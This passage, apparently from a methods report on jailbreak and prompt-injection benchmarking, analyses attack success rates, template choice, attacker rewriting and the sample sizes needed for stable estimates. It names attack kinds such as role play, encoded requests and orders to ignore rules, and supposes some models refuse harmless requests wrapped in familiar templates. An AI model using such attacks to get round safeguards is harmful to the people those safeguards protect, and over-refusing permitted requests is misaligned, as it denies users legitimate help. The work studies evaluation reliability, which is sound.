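The two columns differ in the number of attempts as well as the wording. Chen and colleagues did not run the original text 64 times, so the effect of repetition alone is unknown, but the formula for repeated attempts sets a limit on it. If attempts are independent and 0.49% of those against GPT-5.5 succeed on average, 64 attempts can break at most about 27% of tasks. Even if the five successes understate GPT-5.5's true rate by as much as chance plausibly allows, the limit is about 52%, so rewriting must explain part of the rise to 65%. For Sonnet 5, the limit is 73%, well above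 the 31% reached, so repetition could in principle explain the whole increase.

The choice of attacker may also favour some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the revised text. The first two were also targets, and Opus 4.7 comes from the same developer as Sonnet 5. A model might be unusually good or bad at finding weaknesses in itself or in models from the same developer, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the target's resistance.

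Formatting seems to have a smaller effect on rankings. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked models to detect injections in the same pages, shown as HTML (the code behind a web page) or as Markdown (a simpler text format). They ranked 17 detectors on a score that combines missed attacks with false alarms. The HTML and Markdown rankings had a correlation of 0.79, so about one pair in ten changed order. Detecting an injection is a different task from resisting it, though, and many models followed instructions they had flagged as attacks in the detection test.

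### The MLCommons benchmark

Most public comparisons use fixed attacks. The most carefully documented recent example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), which completes the work begun in version 0.5.

The team tested eight open models, choosing them mainly by number of downloads. Three were smaller (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B), and five were larger (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Each model received 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, both in plain form and inside attacks. The team implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis because of a limitation in the judge.

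The judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives usable help. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the usable-help scale counts.

The main result is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. Across all models, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

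ASR varied widely with the kind of attack. It averaged 35.7% for role play and similar templates, and 32.8% for attacks that put the request inside a structured format. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules, and two kinds of small text changes had ASRs between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the 11% baseline. These weaker attacks mostly changed how the request was written, without giving the model a pretext or a format to fill in as the strongest ones did. This fits the small average effects of rewording that Zhou and colleagues found.

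These averages show the overall effect of each template, but not whether that effect varies by model. Maple and colleagues chose not to publish each model's results by kind of attack, so a reader can't tell whether role play was the strongest attack on all eight models or only on some. They say such results could help attackers and that the judge isn't accurate enough to support them.

In a check against human labels, the judge marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second figure can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because it would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a model that never gave an unsafe answer, and the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The 859 answers in the human check probably included a smaller share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the full benchmark. The judge's error rate on the benchmark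 is therefore unknown, and the published one can't be used to correct the results.

Maple and colleagues argue that the judge's errors matter less for their grades, which compare each model's unsafe rate with that of a reference model scored by the same judge. This argument holds for errors common to all the models. But if the judge scores one model's style of answer more harshly, that model will look less safe than it is, and the team accepts that such errors may not cancel out.

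### Attacks chosen on particular models

Most of the attacks have settings, such as the template to use or the number of examples to include. To choose them, Maple and colleagues tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 separate requests and three development models: Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B. They kept the settings with the highest ASRs.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, by the same lead author, had argued for reporting every variant, but the benchmark keeps only the strongest settings. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate an attacker who prepares on freely available models before attacking others. But if there is a template-by-model interaction, which settings are strongest depends on the models used to select them.

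Suppose one version of an attack succeeds on 40% of requests to model X and 20% of requests to model Y, while another succeeds on 20% for X and 40% for Y. Averaged over both versions, the models are equally safe. A team that tests both models with only the version that works best on X will report that X is twice as easy to break. Testing on new requests wouldn't fix this, because that version really does work better on X.

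Qwen 2.5 7B was both a development model and one of the eight models tested, so the benchmark is open to this bias. One attack also used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts. Maple and colleagues discovered that overlap after running the tests and acknowledge that Qwen's gap may be too large. They calculate that removing this attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate under attack by at most a tenth of its rate of safe answers. If the unsafe rate were 30%, for example, it would fall by at most 7 percentage points. They conclude that Qwen's grade would not change.

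This limit covers only the attack that Qwen helped write. The team also chose the other attacks' settings partly by how well they worked on Qwen, and the calculation doesn't remove that advantage. The bias may be modest because Qwen was one of three development models, but the published results aren't enough to estimate it.

The development models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are both small, so the process may have favoured settings that work on small models. This might also contribute to the contrast between small and large models. The process doesn't seem to have done much harm to relatives of the development models, since Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both did better under attack than without it.

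### Models that did better under attack

A jailbreak is supposed to make a model less safe, so a negative Resilience Gap needs explaining. Maple and colleagues suggest three main possibilities. The model may not have understood the altered request, the judge may not have understood the answer, or the model may have recognized the attack and refused because of it. They can't determine from their data which of these happened.

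A model may plausibly fail to understand an encoded request. Maple and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model too weak to decode a request gives a harmless answer, while a more capable one can be broken unless its safety training covers the encoded form. However, this explanation would fit small models better than large ones, and all three negative gaps occur in large models.

Recognition of the attack seems a more likely explanation for those models, though no one has tested it on them. The attacks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers could have trained their models on similar text. A model trained this way might refuse anything inside a familiar template, even a harmless request, and so look safer with the template than without it.

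To test whether a model is recognizing the templates, researchers could put harmless requests into them. A model that refused those as well would be reacting to the template. They could also rewrite the template and see whether the attack success rate rises. Maple and colleagues say that in future work they may separate refusals caused by the template from those caused by the request.

Recognizing known attacks is still useful because many attackers copy them, but it is little evidence that a model will resist a new template. Two models could have the same ASR even if one refuses because it recognizes the attack's wording and the other because it recognizes the harm in the request. The first model would be much easier to break by rewording the attack.

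A gap of a point or two could also be chance, since each model's baseline comes from 264 answers. How the team chose requests may contribute too. They first sent about 12,000 requests in plain form to twelve models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely. This favours requests that sometimes work without an attack, which raises the baseline and leaves less room for an attack to increase it.

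A negative gap can also hide a serious weakness, because it averages over eleven attacks. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests, to 5% of requests under each of ten attacks, and to 60% under the eleventh. Its average under attack would be 10%, for a gap of −2 points, even though an attacker who used the eleventh template could get unsafe answers to most requests.

### How far a model ranking carries over

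Everything around a request can interact with the model, even when no one is attacking. Gringras (2026) studied this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (first released in March, revised in October) using scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model in a product. Six models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, and the analysis covered 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

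One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, although the average change across models was only 0.4 points.

The form of the question also changed which model looked best. In the sycophancy tests, GPT-5.2 did best on multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 did best on open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of this reversal may come from the different scoring methods.

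Gringras then estimated how well the models' overall ranking would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks. The measure, a generalizability coefficient, ranges from 0 if differences between the models' average scores would not carry over at all to 1 if they would carry over completely. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

The interval is so wide that the ranking could be almost worthless or quite reliable, so the low central estimate is weak evidence that rankings fail to carry over. The estimate also changed a lot depending on the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include all six models, and zero on the data before the study's exclusions. The intervals for these three estimates also included zero.

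The uncertainty is so large because the main calculation covered only five models. Gemini 3 Pro was excluded because it had no valid sycophancy results. Tens of thousands of answers can't make up for having so few models to rank. Most of the instability came from the benchmarks, which measure quite different things, so the coefficient shouldn't be read as an estimate for attack templates. Gringras estimates that doubling the scaffolds to eight and tripling the benchmarks to twelve would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

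### Giving every model the same text or the same attacker

With fixed templates, every model receives the same words. If the judge and settings are also the same and don't favor any model, a difference in ASR reflects how the models respond to those texts. This is the right comparison for a company worried about people who copy published jailbreaks. It can mislead if one developer trained its model on those texts and another didn't, and it barely distinguishes the models when every ASR is close to zero.

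When testers tune the attack to each model, the wording varies between models but the attacker stays the same. The result measures how often that attacker succeeds with a given amount of effort, so it depends on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. For example, Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without a program that screens pages for injections. The program lowered the ASR by 19 points when the attacker had eight attempts, but by only 9 points when the attacker had 64.

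Comparing the results of a tuned attack on one model with those of a fixed attack on another is not meaningful. For example, a gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR under CAISI's new attacks and another model's ASR under the old ones would reflect the effort put into each test as much as any difference between the models.

Attack text tuned on one model and then used on others puts the first model at a disadvantage. If another model has a higher ASR even though the text wasn't tuned on it, that model is probably weaker against that kind of attack. If its ASR is lower, it may be safer, or the text may just suit it less well. The same caution applies to Qwen 2.5 7B's results in the MLCommons benchmark.

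GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 both resisted about 98% or more of attacks that used copied text, so a buyer has little reason to choose between them on security. Against an attacker who can revise the text up to 64 times, Sonnet 5 is much safer, although the attacker would still succeed against it on almost a third of tasks.

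## How many templates a stable estimate needs

The mean ASR over a few templates depends partly on which templates the tester happened to pick, and using more templates makes the mean more stable. The number needed depends on how widely ASR varies between templates and how large a margin of error the tester can accept. Comparing two models can take far fewer templates than measuring one, but it can also take more.

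### Four sources of error

Suppose a tester draws some templates and some harmful requests at random from much larger collections, then tries every template on every request. The mean ASR can miss the true average over both collections for four reasons:

- The tester happened to draw unusually strong or weak templates.
- The requests were unusually easy or hard.
- Some of the templates happened to suit some of the requests.
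- The model's random choice of words produced more or fewer successes than usual.

Each source has its own variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Let *T* be the variance between templates, *R* the variance between requests, *I* the variance from the interaction of the two, and *E* the variance between repeated runs. With *t* templates, *r* requests and *k* runs of every combination, the variance of the mean ASR is

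*T*/*t* + *R*/*r* + *I*/(*tr*) + *E*/(*trk*).

Adding requests shrinks the last three terms but not the first, which depends only on the number of templates.

In an invented example, the true mean ASR is 60% and the templates' ASRs have a standard deviation of 10 points, so *T* is 0.01. The other variances are *R* = 0.08, *I* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.10. Each row of the table uses 3,000 answers. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated mean, a range that should include the true mean 95% of the time.

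| Templates | Requests | Runs of each combination | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10 | ±12.9 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | ±11.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | ±6.7 points |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | ±17.6 points |

With three templates, even an unlimited number of requests would leave a margin of 11.3 points. The last row shows the opposite mistake of using plenty of templates but too few requests.

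Repeating runs helps least here. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derived a formula for ordinary benchmarks, where the template stays fixed. With *n* questions, *k* answers to each, an average success rate μ and a variance σ² between questions, the variance of the score is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(*nk*) + σ²/*n*.

The first part comes from the model's randomness and approaches zero as *k* grows. The second comes from the choice of questions, and extra answers don't affect it. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, drawing 50 answers per question instead of one lowered the standard error of Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 0.95 to 0.68 points. Neither figure includes error from the choice of template, because the template never changed.

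### Generalizability theory

Education researchers faced this problem long before language models existed, because a pupil's mark depends on which questions the examiners chose and who graded the answers. Their solution was generalizability theory. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the theory treats a test as a sample from all the questions, graders and occasions the examiners could have used.

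In a generalizability study, researchers collect a grid of results and estimate how much variance comes from each source. In a design study, they then put those variances into the formula with different sample sizes to predict the error of tests they haven't run yet. The table of four designs is a small design study with invented variances.

Estimating *T* requires a correction because random error makes the templates' measured ASRs vary more than their true ASRs. The textbook's correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance. Separating *I* from *E* requires at least two runs of the same combinations, because with one run, a template that suits a request looks the same as a lucky attempt.

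Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, carried out a large design study of benchmarks that use AI judges. It covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), nine judges and about 350,000 judgments. The key quantity is the generalizability coefficient, which Gringras used to estimate how well a ranking carries over. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the coefficient can't exceed

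*S*/(*S* + *J*),

where *S* is the variance between systems and *J* is the variance from judges rating particular systems unusually high or low. On a conversation benchmark called MT-Bench, the limit for a single current judge was 0.798, just short of the usual target of 0.8. No number of questions could reach the target, but five judges could reach it with 30 questions.

The same algebra applies to a safety ranking that uses one template, where *J* is the variance of the template-by-model interaction and extra requests can't reduce it. Anand's numbers don't apply, because they depend heavily on how the judges scored. When judges picked the better of two answers instead of grading each one, the limit rose to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

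Anand also found that the smallest difference a benchmark could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. Most of those comparisons used other benchmarks, so this is only a rough sign that many published gains are too small to trust.

A design study also shows which part of an evaluation to expand. In the scaffold study by Gringras, about 59% of the variance came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Adding benchmarks should therefore improve the reliability of the study's ranking more than adding questions to the existing benchmarks would.

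### Sample sizes from the PAIR rates

The PAIR experiment in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* provides real numbers for attack templates. With three rounds on Mistral 7B, the three templates had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%. Their mean is 59% and their standard deviation is 8.7 points. If *s* is the standard deviation and *m* is the margin of error the tester wants, the number of templates needed is

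(1.96 × *s*/*m*)².

This gives 12 templates for a margin of 5 points and 33 for a margin of 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many templates.

All three templates used the same 100 requests, so the margin applies to new templates on those requests. A tester who also wants to generalize to new requests must add the *R*/*r* term.

Some of the 8.7-point spread is also due to chance. An ASR of about 59% from 100 attempts has a standard error of up to 4.9 points, and removing that much (by subtracting variances) would leave a spread of about 7.2 points from the templates themselves. The 8.7-point figure is still the right one for planning another test that tries each template once on each of 100 requests, because its results will include the same amount of chance variation. With many more requests or runs per template, about 8 templates would be enough for a 5-point margin.

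The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the tester knows the standard deviation. With only three templates to estimate it from, the correct multiplier is 4.3, so the margin on the 59% is about 22 points. The average over all similar templates could plausibly be from 37% to 81%.

The comparison between the two models looks much more precise. Qwen3 0.6B had ASRs of 61%, 64% and 75% under the same three templates, which are 8, 9 and 6 points higher than Mistral's. These differences have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so even with the multiplier of 4.3, the average gap of 7.7 points has a margin of 3.8 points. Authority endorsement was the strongest template on both models, and subtracting one ASR from the other removes most of that shared effect.

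Luck probably made the three gaps look more alike than they are. The requests on which the templates succeeded overlapped about as much as they would if the successes were unrelated, so with 100 requests, chance alone should have given the gaps a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. With that much noise, three gaps this similar would occur only about one time in 20. If the standard deviation is really 7 points, getting a margin of error of 3 points takes about 20 templates, or fewer with more requests per template.

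### When models react differently to templates

Using the same templates on both models helps only if the templates affect both models in the same way. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations of the two models' ASRs, and let *c* be the correlation between those ASRs across templates. The variance of the gap is

*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*c* *s*₁*s*₂.

The next table shows how many templates it would take to estimate the gap between Mistral and Qwen with a 3-point margin at different correlations, using their standard deviations of 8.7 and 7.4 points.

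| Correlation between the models | Standard deviation of the gap | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996 (as measured) | 1.5 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 points | 29 |
| 0 | 11.4 points | 56 |
| −0.5 | 13.9 points | 84 |

The first row shows how misleading a lucky pilot can be, since a single template isn't enough to compare two models. When the correlation is zero, giving both models the same templates is no better than drawing new ones for each, and estimating the gap takes more templates than estimating Mistral's ASR alone. A negative correlation makes sharing templates worse than drawing new ones. Adding requests doesn't fix this, because the interaction is between the templates and the models.

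Interactions can be strong in attack data. In the 6,830 prompt-injection attempts by Sakib and colleagues, moving the injected text between a tool's output and its description made almost no difference on average over the 13 models. But a statistical model fitted the data far better when it allowed the effect of placement to vary between models. The test statistic for the improvement was 1,036, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Using the same placement to compare two models therefore removes only the average effect, which was already close to zero, and leaves the interaction.

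Shared effects and interactions can also occur together. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave an AI judge 100 versions of its instructions and had it score four models. Some versions consistently raised all four models' scores, yet the models' ranking changed in 36% of the versions.

### How far to trust a pilot

A pilot uses few templates, so its estimate of the standard deviation can be far off. If the templates' ASRs roughly follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate from three templates. The table shows what this means for a 5-point margin when the pilot estimate is 8.7 points.

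| Templates in the pilot | True value relative to the estimate | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6 times | 4 to several hundred |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times | 6 to 39 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 times | 7 to 25 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 times | 8 to 22 |

The figure of 12 templates from the PAIR data is therefore only a rough guide. A pilot with 10 to 20 templates is much more useful, and increasing the number from 20 to 30 adds little.

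Estimates from studies outside red teaming have been similarly imprecise. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) measures how many brands chatbots recommend. Using five wordings of one question to Gemini, it estimated that 56 runs would be enough to tell the wordings apart reliably, but the plausible range was from 19 runs to infinitely many. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate school lessons using several kinds of prompt. The choice of prompt by itself explained about 2% of the variation in error, with an interval from 0% to 58%.

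Existing data can sometimes replace a new pilot. The dataset in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) combines 2,949 questions with 20 attack templates, and ten models from 2024 answered the resulting prompts. Twenty templates are enough to estimate *T* reasonably well, at least for models of that period.

The calculation also assumes that the tester drew the templates at random, which is rarely true of published ones. Researchers mostly publish templates that worked, which raises the average ASR, but developers then train their models to resist those templates, which lowers it. The margin of error doesn't include these biases, and collecting more templates from the same sources doesn't reduce them.

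Near-copies also add less information than an equal number of distinct problems. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems, many of which were the same problem with different details. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem followed a different pattern, and 9.2 points when there were ten problems from each of ten patterns.

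Statisticians adjust for such copies with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of copies in each family and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of templates by the design effect gives the number of independent templates they are worth. Suppose a tester has 12 templates in four families of three, with a ρ of 0.7. The design effect is 2.4, so the 12 templates are worth only five. Qiu's mathematics problems had a ρ of 0.74, but attack templates may be more or less alike than that.

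### Testing part of the grid with PromptEval

Trying 100 templates on 100 requests takes 10,000 answers, and a judge has to score each one. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed for ordinary benchmarks, estimates the result from a small part of the grid:

1. The tester lists the templates and the questions. Every pairing of a template with a question is one cell of the grid.
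2. The program chooses which cells to test. It repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so the tests spread evenly.
3. The tester runs the chosen cells and records whether each answer was right.
4. The program gives each template a strength *a* and each question a difficulty *d*. It picks the values that best fit the recorded results, assuming that the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)).
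5. It uses this formula to fill in the untested cells, then averages the tested and predicted cells to get a score for each template.
6. It sorts the scores, which gives the median and other points in the distribution, such as the score that only the top 5% of templates exceed.

For example, a template with a strength of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. More advanced versions, which generally did better, predict a template's strength from its text, so results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

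Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval with budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers on three benchmarks. One was MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, which 15 open models answered under 100 templates. For an MMLU subject, 200 answers, on average less than 1% of the possible template-question pairs, were enough to estimate the median template's score accurately. Estimating the scores of the best and worst templates usually took more. Overall, the method gave accurate estimates with about two to four times as many answers as testing a single template takes. Its advantage over simple averaging shrank when there were only a fifth as many templates.

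PromptEval reduces the testing each template needs, but its results describe only the templates on the list. If that list is a sample from a wider population, the *T*/*t* error remains. Maia Polo and colleagues generated their MMLU templates with an approach from Sclar and colleagues, and they acknowledge that choosing the right set of templates is now the main difficulty.

The method would probably work less well on attack data than on exam questions. The formula assumes that a stronger template is stronger on every question, but different attack templates often succeed on different requests. A tester might still get good estimates of each template's average, but finding the share of requests that at least one template breaks would require actual results for each request. The high end of the distribution, which matters most to an attacker, also takes the most answers to estimate. If only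 1% of attacks succeed, 400 answers would include about four successes, too few to tell 100 templates apart.

No published study seems to have applied PromptEval to jailbreaks. The closest later work, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), uses stored answers from previously tested models to predict how vulnerable a new model will be. This reduces the work of testing each new model, but doesn't estimate how much the ASR varies between templates.

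### A procedure for choosing the number

These methods combine into a procedure for testing one or more models:

1. Define the population of templates. The definition should cover the kinds of attack, the source of the templates, how much weight each kind gets, and which variants count as one family.
2. Decide whether the result should apply only to the chosen requests or to similar ones too, and set the margin of error.
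3. Run a pilot with at least 10 templates, and preferably 20, from different families. Use the same requests for every template, and run some combinations at least twice.
4. Calculate the standard deviation between templates for one model's ASR, or between gaps for a comparison. Use the formula to find the number of templates, and multiply it by the design effect if they come in families.
5. Draw the templates by the rules from the first step, and use the same ones on every model.
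6. Report the mean with its margin of error, the standard deviation, and each template's ASR on each model. Recalculate the margin from the full results, because the pilot's standard deviation may have been wrong.

The number of templates needed depends on which templates the claim covers. PAIR's developers released only three templates, and the experiment on Mistral used all of them, so a claim about PAIR as released has no template error. The figures of 12 and 33 apply only if the three templates stand for a wider population of persuasion templates. If that population is a fixed list of *N* templates and the tester uses *t* of them, the tester can multiply the template term in the variance by roughly 1 − *t*/*N*. Testing 12 templates from a list of 20 would cut that term by 60%.

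In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) replace the formula in the fourth step with a simulation. They run one model under 100 variations of the prompts and treat the results as the truth. They then draw many smaller sets of variations and find the smallest size that comes within 1 point of the truth at least 90% of the time. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can understate the number needed when the population of variations is much larger than 100, because the error of a smaller set necessarily falls to zero as the set approaches all 100.

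The number of templates needed varied by model and benchmark. A small Llama model needed at least as many as a larger one, so Lior and colleagues suggest using small models for cheap pilots. That may not work for attacks, because a small model that almost always complies and a large one that almost always refuses would both show little variation between templates, while a model between those extremes could show a lot.

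A pilot can require more answers than the test it is meant to plan. Qiu's took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it saves work only if the tester reuses it. Results from earlier models can serve as the pilot instead. On a set of programming tasks, Qiu used the results of three earlier systems to predict how much concentrating the tasks in a few projects would increase the error for a typical new system. The median prediction was off by about 1%. Testers who publish the outcome of every request under every template therefore let others plan their tests without running a new pilot.

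Technical faults can also distort the estimate of run-to-run variation. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of the first response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. A tester should check that each repeated run generates a new response.

Beyond this check, extra runs are a low priority when estimating a mean ASR. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request when the runs are spread over several temperatures, but that advice is for deciding how a model treats each request. Testers can usually improve their estimate of the mean more by collecting the same number of answers from new templates or requests.

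The procedure is less reliable for any-success ASR. Qiu tried a similar correction on scores that counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time when the problems came from 10 patterns, and 85% of the time when they came from 20. A tester who wants an any-success ASR should draw several separate sets of templates and see how much the result varies between them.

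### Attackers who rewrite

Adding templates makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a tester draws 100 templates at random and all of them fail on a particular request. With 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 3% of the templates in the population work on that request. The catalogue by Timm and colleagues yields more than 100 million variants, so 3% would be more than 3 million working attacks.

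An attacker who rewrites prompts isn't limited to that population of templates, because they can see why one version failed and write another that no one has used before. In both the study by Guo and colleagues and BrowseSafe++, rewriting often succeeded where fixed text had almost always failed. Sampling more of the old templates could not have revealed either result.

To measure the threat from attackers who rewrite their prompts, a tester has to sample the attackers' searches as well as templates. The tester can run the same rewriting attacker several times on each request, starting afresh each time, and report how the attack success rate (ASR) grows with the number of attempts. The variance formula still applies, with independent searches in place of templates. The result describes attackers with that skill and budget, and a better attacker could succeed more often.
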